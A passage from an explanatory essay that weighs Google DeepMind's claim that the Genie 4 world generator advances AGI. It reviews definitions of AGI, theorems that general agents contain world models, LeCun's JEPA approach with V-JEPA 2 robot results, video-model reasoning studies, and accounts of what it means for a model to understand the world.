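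Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". The closest thing to a physical skill on their list is moving a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, quickly and accurately. One of their sample questions asks what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, and a system can answer that in words without having seen a bottle fall.

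Genie 4 looks optional under this definition. GPT-5 was missing 43 points. Ten of them were for long-term memory storage, on which it scored zero, and seven were for speed. It lost six each for working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing, four for hearing, three for reasoning and one for general knowledge. Later models have presumably closed some of these gaps. Practice in generated worlds might help with visual processing and with keeping track of location, which is one part of working memory. It is hard to see how it would help with long-term memory storage, such as remembering a story heard last week.

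The definition also doesn't require an agent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, observes that this kind of test leaves out autonomous agency. Google wants generated worlds in order to train agents, so if a system can qualify by answering questions well, those worlds serve a goal the definition doesn't require. The paper also concludes that the 2025 systems fail the well-educated-adult standard, because a system has to match people across the whole range of abilities and can't make up for a weak memory with excellent mathematics.

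That rule also limits the partial-achievement reading. Hendrycks and colleagues count generating images and short videos as a visual processing skill, so Genie 4 would earn some credit. But even a perfect score for visual processing would give a generator only 10 points out of 100.

### DeepMind's own definitions

DeepMind has a longer history with the term "AGI" than most companies. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) credits Mark Gubrud with the first use, in a 1997 paper, and says that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001 as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. One requirement in the book was that a system learn to solve problems it "didn't know about at the time of [its] creation". This fits the argument for Genie rather well, because an agent that meets a new world every day gets constant practice with unfamiliar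 situations.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google proposed *Levels of AGI*, which graded systems on how general they were and how well they performed. According to *AGI Defined*, a DeepLearning.AI summary, it measured performance on cognitive tasks and counted the large models of that time as "emerging AGI". Grading makes the partial-achievement reading easier to state, since a system can be somewhat general. It doesn't obviously favour Genie 4, which generates many kinds of places but does only one kind of thing with them.

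Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, published the successor in March 2026. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would give a system and a large sample of adults the same tasks, then measure what share of the adults the system outperforms on each faculty. The adults should have at least the equivalent of a high-school education, a lower bar than the well-educated adult that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

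Burnell and colleagues assess what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system that learned everything from text would pass if it scored well enough. Their framework requires no particular training method, and anyone who thinks Genie is necessary has to show it by experiment. They list "motor movements" as an example of generation, alongside speech, text and computer control, but their description of the faculty doesn't say that a system must produce all of them. Genie 4 would therefore be useful to an evaluator who required movement, but might not be to one who accepted typing.

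DeepMind's framework mostly concerns cognition, so Genie has a smaller role in it than the phrase "a stepping stone to AGI" suggests. Google's case would be stronger if its own account of AGI put more weight on physical skill.

### AGI with a body

Some definitions of AGI do include physical tasks. Gubrud's covers "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed", and many such operations involve handling objects. A plumber, for example, uses human intelligence to diagnose a leak and then has to use a wrench on the pipe.

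The theory that Hendrycks and colleagues use gives an idea of what a physical definition would add. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad human abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors. It includes touch, the kinesthetic sense (of the body's own position and movement), psychomotor ability and psychomotor speed. Suppose a definition added these four to the existing ten and weighted all fourteen equally. A perfect mind with no physical skill would then score

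10 / 14 ≈ 71%

and the missing 29% would all be physical. No researcher has proposed this score, but it shows how much a definition can change the distance still to travel.

Under a definition like this one, Genie 4, or something like it, looks central. Robots learn slowly in real kitchens and break cups while learning to handle them. In a generated world they can practice without breaking anything, and with more variety than hand-built environments offer. But Genie 4 produces only pictures and sound, so a robot could practice reaching for a cup it sees but not feeling the cup start to slip. A physical simulator that calculates contact forces can supply some of what is missing, so even under this definition Genie 4 is one tool among several.

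### The marketing complaint and the reply

Critics have a simpler explanation for the slogan, which is that the term AGI helps sell products. Monroe calls AGI "a meta marketing term" that suggests an AI greater than AI. Huang's declaration drew the same response. TechSpot ran the headline *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, referring to the chips that Nvidia makes for training AI. Huang had already declared AGI once in 2026, and the September announcement mentioned Nvidia's hardware. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* also treats the declaration as a sales pitch. So by the time Eric Hal Schwartz wrote his TechRadar column on Genie 4, readers had heard a good deal of this.

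Google also has a product to sell. On the Genie 4 product page, the two sentences about AGI and the physical world come directly before an invitation to join the waiting list for Project Genie, which is open to paying subscribers.

The reply is that DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI, and it is fair for a lab to explain how a project serves its purpose. In the Project Genie post, Google calls this "our AGI mission". Legg was using the term years before DeepMind existed. The researchers also made the claim at NeurIPS, to specialists who could judge it. AGI is also not the main selling point of Genie 4, since the one-line summary that Hadsell and colleagues attached to their announcement mentions sound, physics, human motion and Gemini, but not AGI.

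This reply answers the charge of insincerity well. It doesn't show that the claim is true, because a laboratory can sincerely believe in a project that turns out to be a detour. It also doesn't excuse the claim's vagueness. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the ten-faculty framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they also launched a public competition to build the tests it needs. Seven months later, Google DeepMind could have given critics a prediction to check by naming the faculties it expected generated worlds to improve, most obviously learning and planning.

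## Does general intelligence need a world model, and of what kind?

A robot that plans its actions needs an internal world model to predict their results, but that doesn't mean it needs an external simulator such as Genie 4. The first aeroplane pilots learned how an aircraft responds to its controls by flying. An agent could likewise build its internal model from real experience, from recordings, or perhaps from reading.

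*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers apply the term "world model" to predictive models, video generators and learned simulators alike. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error with the help of a predictive model. Wang, Chen and colleagues explain in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) that this model usually develops together with the agent's policy, whereas a video generator usually learns by passively watching footage, without a policy or a goal.

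Still, an engineer can move a network from one role to the other. If a robot used a video generator to draw the outcome of each possible push and chose the best one, the generator would be the robot's internal model. People disagree about whether it would be a good model.

### The theorem that general agents contain world models

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that machines could behave intelligently without any internal model, because "the world is its own best model" (quoted in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, 2026). On this view, a robot looks at a cup, reacts, and looks again.

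*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. It also proves that an outsider can recover this model from the agent's choices.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. For each state s, action a and possible next state s′ there is a probability P that taking a in s leads to s′. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on the error. The theorem also assumes that:

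- the probabilities never change;
- the agent sees the full state of the environment;
- the agent can get from any state to any other, given enough steps;
- the agent always makes the same choice when it has the same goal and the same history.

The simplest goals are to bring about some state now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and a goal can also include alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either repairs a machine through a sequence of steps or finds an engineer and reports the fault. A goal's *depth* n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

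The theorem covers imperfect agents, as long as they have *bounded regret*. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have, so the threshold is lower for harder goals. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

If the agent meets this condition for some depth greater than one, its choices determine an estimate P̂ of every probability in the environment, with

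|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a push has a 30% chance of knocking an unbreakable cup off a table. For an agent with δ = 0, goals of depth 11 guarantee an estimate of that probability within about 0.20 of the truth, which is nearly useless. The error falls to 0.065 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that achieves very long goals only occasionally needs a good model. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, but if it maintains that rate for goals up to depth 1,001, its model must be accurate to within 0.065.

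### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The proof works by offering the agent bets. With the cup, it goes roughly like this:

1. The questioner picks a state, an action and a result: the cup is near the edge, the robot pushes it, and it lands on the floor.
2. The questioner sets a goal with two ways to succeed. The robot must make the push ten times, putting the cup back each time, and either the cup falls at most k times or it falls more than k times. The robot's first move commits it to one of these, say the left hand for "at most k" and the right hand for "more than k".
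3. The questioner repeats this for every k from 0 to 10. If the push has a 30% chance of knocking the cup off, the chance of at most two falls is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore picks "more than two" when k is 2, and switches to "at most three" when k is 3.
4. The switch at three tells the questioner that the probability is near three in ten. More pushes per bet give a finer estimate.

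An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which is why δ appears in the bound. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers the whole model. The proof uses only a small set of bets like these, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every goal.

Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. To knock the cup off with its next move, a robot needs to know which push is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

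They also tried the method on a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on its strictest assumption, although real environments such as kitchens have far more than 20 states.

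### What kind of model the theorem guarantees

The theorem guarantees less than the paper's title suggests. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it proves a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, and an outsider could extract an accurate model from it, even though the table would never predict anything. So Brooks could be right that an agent can act by reflex, but learning reflexes that good would take at least as much information as learning how the environment works.

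The bound also allows large relative errors about rare events. If a push has a one in 1,000 chance of cracking a cup, a perfect agent at depth 101 can be wrong about that chance by 0.0045, more than four times its true value. Real cups also violate the assumption that an agent can always return to an earlier state, because a smashed cup can't be restored and pushed again.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that see only part of the environment. The extended theorem requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that chooses between two bets by tossing a coin gets at least half the best success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about a world model.

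Cifuentes points out that the extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. So if trainers reward a robot with a camera for making the picture look right, the theorem no longer guarantees that it learns about actual cups and not just pictures of them.

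*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires competence on average rather than at every goal, which is closer to how real agents behave, but its guarantee is weaker. In the original theorem, deeper goals can drive the error towards zero for any failure rate below 100%. In Nayebi's version, if an agent falls 10% short of the best possible success rate on average, the error bound never drops below 0.1, however deep the goals go.

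Nayebi also shows that the recovered model generally can't answer questions about what would have happened if the action had been different. Suppose a hard push sends the cup to the floor. The model gives the odds of a fall after a hard push and after a light one, but those odds don't settle whether the cup would have stayed on the table that time if the push had been light. A damp patch on the table might have made it slide off either way.

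All these versions assume that somebody tells the agent its goal, and the questioner learns about its world model by changing that goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops that assumption. The agent sees only its own history, more like a robot switched on in an unfamiliar kitchen, so anything it knows about the world must be in its memory.

Nayebi argues that no such theorem can show that an agent's world model must cover differences that its goals never test. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), by Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues including Richens, reaches a compatible result. It proves that agents able to carry out short instructions such as "pick up the red block" must have *partial* world models, which make predictions only about the situations and actions that matter for those instructions.

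This supports a restricted form of the first premise of Google's argument, that general intelligence needs a model of the world. An agent that can achieve many long goals in an environment must carry information about how that environment responds. If AGI is defined to cover only desk work, the environment might consist of documents, software and colleagues, and the model might include little about physical objects such as cups. The theorems don't require the model to produce pictures, or the agent to have learned it in a generated world.

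### LeCun's case against predicting pixels

Turing Award winner Yann LeCun agrees that machines need internal world models but thinks Google's generators are the wrong kind. In a September 2026 lecture at ECCV, a computer vision conference, he called pixel prediction a false problem, according to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* ("Yann LeCun's full-length lecture"). He also considers large language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). His new company, AMI Labs, is staking $1.03 billion on world models.

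He objects that video generators waste effort on details they can't predict. A model can predict the path of a thrown ball but not the exact position of each blade of grass behind it. A video generator has to draw the grass anyway. Genie avoids a blur by sampling one possible frame, but its network still has to devote capacity to grass that doesn't affect where the ball lands.

LeCun's alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of what comes next. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a paper LeCun co-wrote at Meta, apply it to video. An encoder turns a video into a *representation*, which is a large array of numbers. In training, the system hides parts of the video, and a second network, the predictor, uses the representation of the visible parts to predict the representation of the hidden ones. Training reduces

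‖ predicted representation − actual representation ‖

and the system never draws a picture. For a sliding cup, the representation might keep the cup's position and speed and leave out the play of light on its glaze.

If the encoder produced the same numbers for every video, the predictor would always be right and the system would have learned nothing. To prevent this collapse, the target representation comes from a second copy of the encoder, whose settings are a slowly moving average of the first one's, so training can't directly change the target to make the prediction easier.

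Google DeepMind's own MuZero lends some support to abstract prediction. It reached superhuman performance in several domains with a learned model that predicts only what matters for planning, as the survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes.

But leaving things out is risky, because the encoder learns what to keep before anyone has given the robot a task. The light on the cup's glaze, for example, may be the only sign of a crack. Assran and colleagues accept that a planner of this kind can't do better than the information in its representation allows. Slogans also overstate the contrast with video generators, since many generators predict in a compressed space too and then turn the result into pixels. Unlike a JEPA, though, they have to keep enough detail in that space to redraw the scene.

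### What V-JEPA 2 did with a robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and a record of the arm's movements. The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts how the encoder's representation will change if the arm moves in a given way.

A person gives the system a photograph of the desired result, and the system plans how to reach it using an internal world model. It tries out hundreds of possible movements in its predictor and compares each predicted representation with that of the photograph. After several rounds of refinement, the arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

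The team tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with two other systems, both fine-tuned on the same robot dataset. Octo is a policy that imitates recorded robot behaviour and doesn't plan with a world model. Cosmos is a video generator from Nvidia, and the team used it as the arm's internal model in place of V-JEPA 2-AC. Each percentage below comes from ten trials in the second laboratory.

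| Task | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 0% | 50% |

Cosmos was also far slower. On the same graphics card, it took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates. Picking up and placing an object takes 18 movements, so planning them takes 72 minutes with Cosmos and under five with V-JEPA 2-AC.

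Eight successes out of ten against none is much too large a difference to be luck. The smaller differences are less reliable. For example, V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup more often than it grasped it, although placing a cup requires grasping it. The team that built V-JEPA 2-AC also ran the comparison, and they believed it was the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so a specialist might have got better results from Cosmos. The comparison is still fairly good evidence that a video generator made a poor internal planner in 2025, partly because generating video of every possible future takes so long.

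V-JEPA 2-AC also had weaknesses. The researchers tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. For picking and placing, they had to supply two extra photographs, one of the arm holding the object and one of the object near its destination. Without these, the system would have had to plan much further ahead, and its errors add up over a long prediction just as Genie's do over a long visit. Predicting in the abstract reduces the computation needed for each step, but it doesn't stop errors from adding up.

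### LeCun's company and collaborators in 2026

AMI Labs has continued to make this argument. In July 2026, its researcher Pascale Fung appeared in Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* (roughly, "AMI Labs' Pascale Fung: as AI enters the real world, world models are indispensable"). The article reports the view that JEPA has a natural structural advantage over generative world models. Tech Times describes late-May preprints from LeCun's circle as supporting JEPA's choice of what to predict, but also as showing that current models are still brittle.

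On 29 October, two days after the Genie 4 release, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study comparing models of very different sizes. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (roughly, "Yann LeCun may have proof that an LLM's size"), a small model well supplied with data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. If so, a good internal model may be small, which counts against the idea that a laboratory must build something as elaborate as Genie to get one. However, the study compared the small model with a language model, not a video generator, and a better picture of the world doesn't necessarily lead to better action in it.

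Other work addresses the brittleness. LeCun, Ying Wang and colleagues at New York University developed a world model that responds to surprises, such as an object that weighs less than expected, while it is planning, according to NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026). *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) bases robot control on predicted V-JEPA-style visual features.

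Even if LeCun is entirely right, his argument leaves much of Google's plan intact. He is arguing about what an agent should have inside it, while Google mainly offers Genie 4 as a place to train and test agents. A JEPA doesn't generate images, so a person can't walk around in its predictions, and a robot whose policy expects camera images can't practise on them. LeCun's argument does weaken the idea that Genie 4 could also serve as the agent's own predictor.

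### The reply from generated video

Supporters of video generators think drawing everything is a strength. In *Video Generation Models as World Models*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a network trained on enough varied footage picks up interactions that are hard to write equations for, such as the behaviour of fluids. Nobody has to decide in advance that the light on the glaze doesn't matter. They also admit that the amount of computing required is a serious obstacle, which is consistent with the four minutes Cosmos took for each movement.

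*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. The Google DeepMind team gave the video generator Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction, and checked whether the resulting eight-second video solved the task. They generated 18,384 videos across 62 tasks they judged by eye and 7 they measured. Veo 3 was not trained specifically for these tasks, which is what "zero-shot" means.

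Veo 3 could do an impressive range of tasks, including outlining the objects in a photograph, showing how air resistance affects a falling object, and taking objects off a pile in a physically sensible order. In one test, a red circle had to slide through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. Given ten attempts at each 5×5 maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes at least once, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier.

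The maze result is particularly useful because it avoids a common objection. Wang and colleagues observe that a generated apple may fall because the model has learned about gravity or because the prompt mentioned falling. The maze prompt asked for the circle to follow the white path to the green circle but didn't give the route, so Veo 3 had to find it. Google's service also uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and Wiedemer and colleagues concede that this model probably solved some tasks, including a Sudoku. But they found that a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve the mazes from the image alone.

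But success within ten attempts is a generous standard. A 78% rate is compatible with a success rate as low as 14% on a single attempt, and a robot carrying a full cup usually gets only one. In the tasks judged by eye, one success in 12 counted as a sign that Veo 3 had the ability. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In a task that involved completing symmetrical patterns, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points on one set of patterns and 64 on another.

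In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested video models, mainly Veo 3, and concluded that they are "not yet reliable" on their own. Veo 3 kept scenes consistent over short spans but was weak at long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. They thought video models showed more promise as visual aids to a separate reasoning model. Google has since paired Genie 4 with Gemini in a similar way.

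Both studies are from 2025, and the improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3 suggests that newer generators do better. The studies show that training on video can produce abilities nobody trained for, which supports the idea that a generator holds usable knowledge. Neither shows that an agent needs a video generator to get that knowledge.

### Language models as a test of necessity

Language models are the best available test of whether general intelligence needs a world model, because they have become very capable by learning mainly from text and images. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October, Anthropic announced in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal version of Claude had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a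 widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. The model found the core of the method with no human input.

These are among the hardest reasoning tasks people have set themselves, and solving either of them doesn't require having explored a physical place. If high-level reasoning required exploring lifelike places, results like these would be very surprising. If AGI is defined to cover only cognitive work, these results are strong evidence against the claim that building it requires a model like Genie.

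A defender of Google could point out that AI can practice mathematics in a way it can't practice housework. A model can use proof-checking software to find out immediately whether a step is valid, with no limit on the number of attempts, but a kitchen provides no such feedback. This is a good argument for the weaker claim that generated worlds would help. If unlimited practice with reliable feedback is part of what made AI good at mathematics, similar practice might make it good at housework. But the feedback has to be reliable, and Genie 4 is much less reliable than a proof checker.

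The same results are much weaker evidence against the premise that a general agent needs an internal world model, because a language model may have one. Zidan and colleagues doubt this, writing that language models lack a grounded understanding of the physical world and a lasting representation of its state, and struggle to plan far ahead. Khetarpal and colleagues give some reason to think otherwise. They used language models to predict what a robot arm's actions would do on a tabletop, and to rule out actions that couldn't work, such as picking up a block from across the room. Because the predictions covered only workable actions, the search for a plan had fewer branches to explore and earned higher rewards than it did with a full world model. They also warn that a language model's predictions can be wrong and can mislead an agent that relies on them. These models seem to have learned some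 of how blocks behave from text, but not all of it.

The premise becomes impossible to refute if every success by a language model counts as proof of a hidden world model. Researchers can test for such a model using the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which identifies the choices that would reveal it. They can also look for one inside the network.

Language models have been weaker at perception and physical tasks. In Wiedemer and colleagues' maze experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3 on small mazes when it received the maze as text, but it generally struggled when it received an image. The rules and walls were the same in both cases, so Gemini had more trouble seeing the maze than reasoning about it.

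More recent models can do some physical work. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. That is far more than one would expect if language models knew nothing about bodies and objects, but well short of AGI under a definition that includes physical work. The test also took place in a simulation, where falls do no damage.

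Outsiders don't know everything OpenAI trained the model on, so they can't rule out that practice in generated worlds contributed to the result. The 39 failures also don't show that the model needs such practice. It might instead need better vision, faster reactions or more recordings of real movement. V-JEPA 2-AC learned to move a cup using less than 62 hours of such recordings.

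## What would count as understanding the world

A robot rewarded for making the picture look right might learn about pictures of cups rather than cups. The TechRadar headline raises the same doubt about Genie 4, which learned from footage. Whether that doubt is justified depends partly on what counts as understanding.

### The argument in the TechRadar headline

Taken at full strength, the objection is an argument with two premises.

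Premise 1: Genie 4's worlds are convincing.

Premise 2: A system can produce convincing worlds without understanding the real one.

Conclusion: Convincing worlds are not evidence that a system understands the real one.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. People without flu cough too, yet a cough is some evidence of flu, because people with flu cough more often. Convincing scenes are likewise evidence of understanding if systems that understand the world produce them more often than systems that don't. How much they should change anyone's mind depends on a ratio:

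odds after seeing the scenes = odds before × P(convincing | understands) / P(convincing | doesn't)

Suppose a sceptic gives a 20% chance that some model understands how objects fall, and expects any model with that understanding to generate convincing falls 90% of the time. If a model without it would succeed 60% of the time, seeing convincing falls should raise the sceptic's estimate from 20% to 27%. If it would succeed only 9% of the time, the estimate should rise to 71%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a gap in the argument. Premise 2 implies only that a model without the understanding has some chance of success, while the conclusion requires that chance to be as high as it is for a model with the understanding.

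There is some reason to think that a video generator would be fairly likely to produce convincing scenes even if it didn't understand the world. Training rewards it for frames that resemble real footage, so we would expect lifelike output whether or not the network had also learned any mechanics. Convincing scenes therefore don't prove understanding, and they are weak evidence of it as long as a system that had learned only what footage looks like would produce similar scenes. This version of the objection is enough to support Schwartz's headline in TechRadar, if "doesn't mean" is short for "doesn't prove".

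A trial of Genie 3 by Starling Lab (2026) illustrates why a viewer's belief in a scene is weak evidence that the scene is accurate. The tester explored a scene, generated from a photograph, of the Dust Bowl, the drought on the American plains in the 1930s. For about thirty seconds, the scene was coherent enough that a casual viewer could have mistaken it for a real place. The parts Genie 3 had invented were as convincing as the parts taken from the photograph, and nothing in the picture marked which were which.

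The evidence that a model understands the world is stronger when it responds convincingly to actions that its training footage probably doesn't contain. A melon that bursts realistically in a trailer is weak evidence, but the evidence would be stronger if a user rolled the melon down a staircase covered in glass bottles and the result looked right.

### Four standards for a falling watermelon

Suppose a watermelon rolls off a stone plinth one metre high. *Visual realism* depends on how the melon looks, including the stripes on the rind and the shadow on the stone, and a viewer can judge it from a single frame. *Physical plausibility* depends on whether the fall and the burst look right to a viewer, so judging it takes several frames.

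Physical accuracy takes a measurement. Ignoring air resistance, a real melon reaches the ground after

√(2 × height / gravity) = √(2 × 1 / 9.81) ≈ 0.45 seconds

which is about 11 frames at Genie 3's rate of 24 a second. If a generated melon takes 14 frames, it is falling as if gravity were 40% weaker than on Earth. Many viewers probably wouldn't notice.

If anything here understands the world, it is the system that made the clip, not the clip itself. Whether the system does depends on why the melon fell correctly and whether it would still have fallen correctly if it had been hollow or had landed on a mattress.

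Systems can meet some of these standards and fail others. A cartoon melon can fall plausibly without looking real, and a photorealistic melon can move implausibly, for example by floating to the ceiling. A physics simulator can time the melon's fall accurately to the millisecond while drawing it as a grey ball. An ordinary camera filming a real melon meets the first three standards perfectly but understands nothing. The "advanced physics" that Hadsell and colleagues advertise in the summary of the Genie 4 announcement could mean plausibility or accuracy, neither of which amounts to understanding.

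### Three accounts of understanding

On one account, understanding is *correct behaviour across new cases*. Genie 4 would have to accurately show melons of many sizes falling from many heights onto many surfaces. Subscribers could test this without seeing inside the model, but they would have trouble establishing that a case was new because they don't know what footage Google used for training. A system could also pass any fixed list of tests by using a large enough collection of separate rules.

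A second account requires *an internal representation of the causes at work*. Genie 4's network would have to contain a pattern of numbers that tracks the melon's speed, and others that track its mass and the strength of gravity. The network would also have to use these patterns, so that changing the one for speed would change how the melon falls. Only somebody with access to the network can check this.

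On the third account, understanding the world requires *correct answers about what would happen if something were changed*. Zidan and colleagues include this in their definition of a world model, which has to support "forward and counterfactual rollouts", meaning predictions of what will happen and of what would have happened otherwise. In a NeurIPS abstract on their own model, Genie 3, Google researchers Philip Ball and Stephen Spencer similarly wrote that typing new events into a running scene lets users "model counterfactuals".

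Whether a generated scene shows understanding of the world depends on what the user types. If the user types "the melon bounces gently off a mattress", they have supplied the answer and Genie only has to illustrate it. Wang and colleagues raise this problem with their falling apple. A fair test changes a cause and leaves the effect unstated. The tester would put a mattress under the plinth and see whether the melon survives, keeping everything else the same, including the randomness used to sample each frame.

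Doubling the melon's mass is an even better test. Apart from a small effect of air resistance, the heavier melon should take just as long to fall but hit the stone with twice the energy. A model that had only learned to loosely associate heavy things with dramatic crashes might also make the melon fall faster.

### An animator, a planetary table and a ball player

The animator who draws convincing falls but knows no mechanics passes the test of new cases if the falls only have to look plausible, but probably fails if they have to be accurate, since nobody measures the timing of falls in a cartoon. Asked to draw a melon falling on the Moon, the animator might slow the fall by a factor that feels right instead of the correct factor, which is about 2.5. The animator understands something, perhaps how falls look on Earth, but that knowledge doesn't extend far beyond familiar cases.

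Astronomers could use tables to predict where Mars would be on a given night long before anyone had a law of gravity. Such a table is accurate for dates nobody has yet observed, so it passes a narrow test of new cases. But it contains nothing about causes, and it can't be used to work out what would happen if the Sun were twice as heavy. Most people would say that the table understands nothing, which counts against treating accurate prediction as sufficient for understanding.

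Someone who catches balls well but can't state any physics still seems to have a practical understanding of how balls move. They cope with new throws, and could probably show where a harder throw would land by running there. This is a problem for the view that understanding requires knowing the laws in words.

But it may not involve representing the causes. If air resistance is negligible, a fielder standing where the ball will land sees the tangent of its angle above the horizon increase at a constant rate. A fielder who runs to keep that rate constant will arrive at the right place without estimating force, mass or gravity. This would work even on the Moon, because the rate stays constant whatever the strength of gravity. So a simple shortcut can sometimes work in very unfamiliar conditions, and success there doesn't prove that the fielder represents gravity. But the shortcut is useless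 for the melon, because it doesn't predict what happens on impact.

These cases suggest that understanding comes in degrees, and that anyone who claims a system has it should specify which changes the system can handle. For Google's purposes, the third account matters most. A robot in training will push objects in ways that no footage shows, and the scene has to respond correctly. Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that world models enable agents to predict "how their actions will affect" an environment. An internal representation of causes matters mainly because it would give some reason to trust the model in untested situations.

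### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

A network can turn out much like the planetary table, as Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, discovered. They wanted to know whether learning to predict a sequence leads a network to the mechanism behind it. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to problems Kepler's geometry couldn't handle. The law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

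F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in each sequence. The transformer had 109 million parameters, about as many as a small language model of 2019.

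The network became an excellent predictor. On solar systems it had not seen, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Its squared error on the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from repeating the last position.

The team then tested whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics in the process. They reasoned that someone who already understands the mechanics should need only a few examples to learn a related task. So they *fine-tuned* the network (briefly continued its training on new examples) and looked at how it generalised from them. They call this method an *inductive bias probe*.

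In the first test they made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. The correct answer was always a simple function of the system's true state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). A network that relied on this state would have given similar answers for similar states. The network they tested often gave different answers for similar states, and similar answers for very different ones.

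In the second test, they had the network predict the force itself. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of other systems. They then took five random samples of its predictions and used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law each sample followed.

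| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

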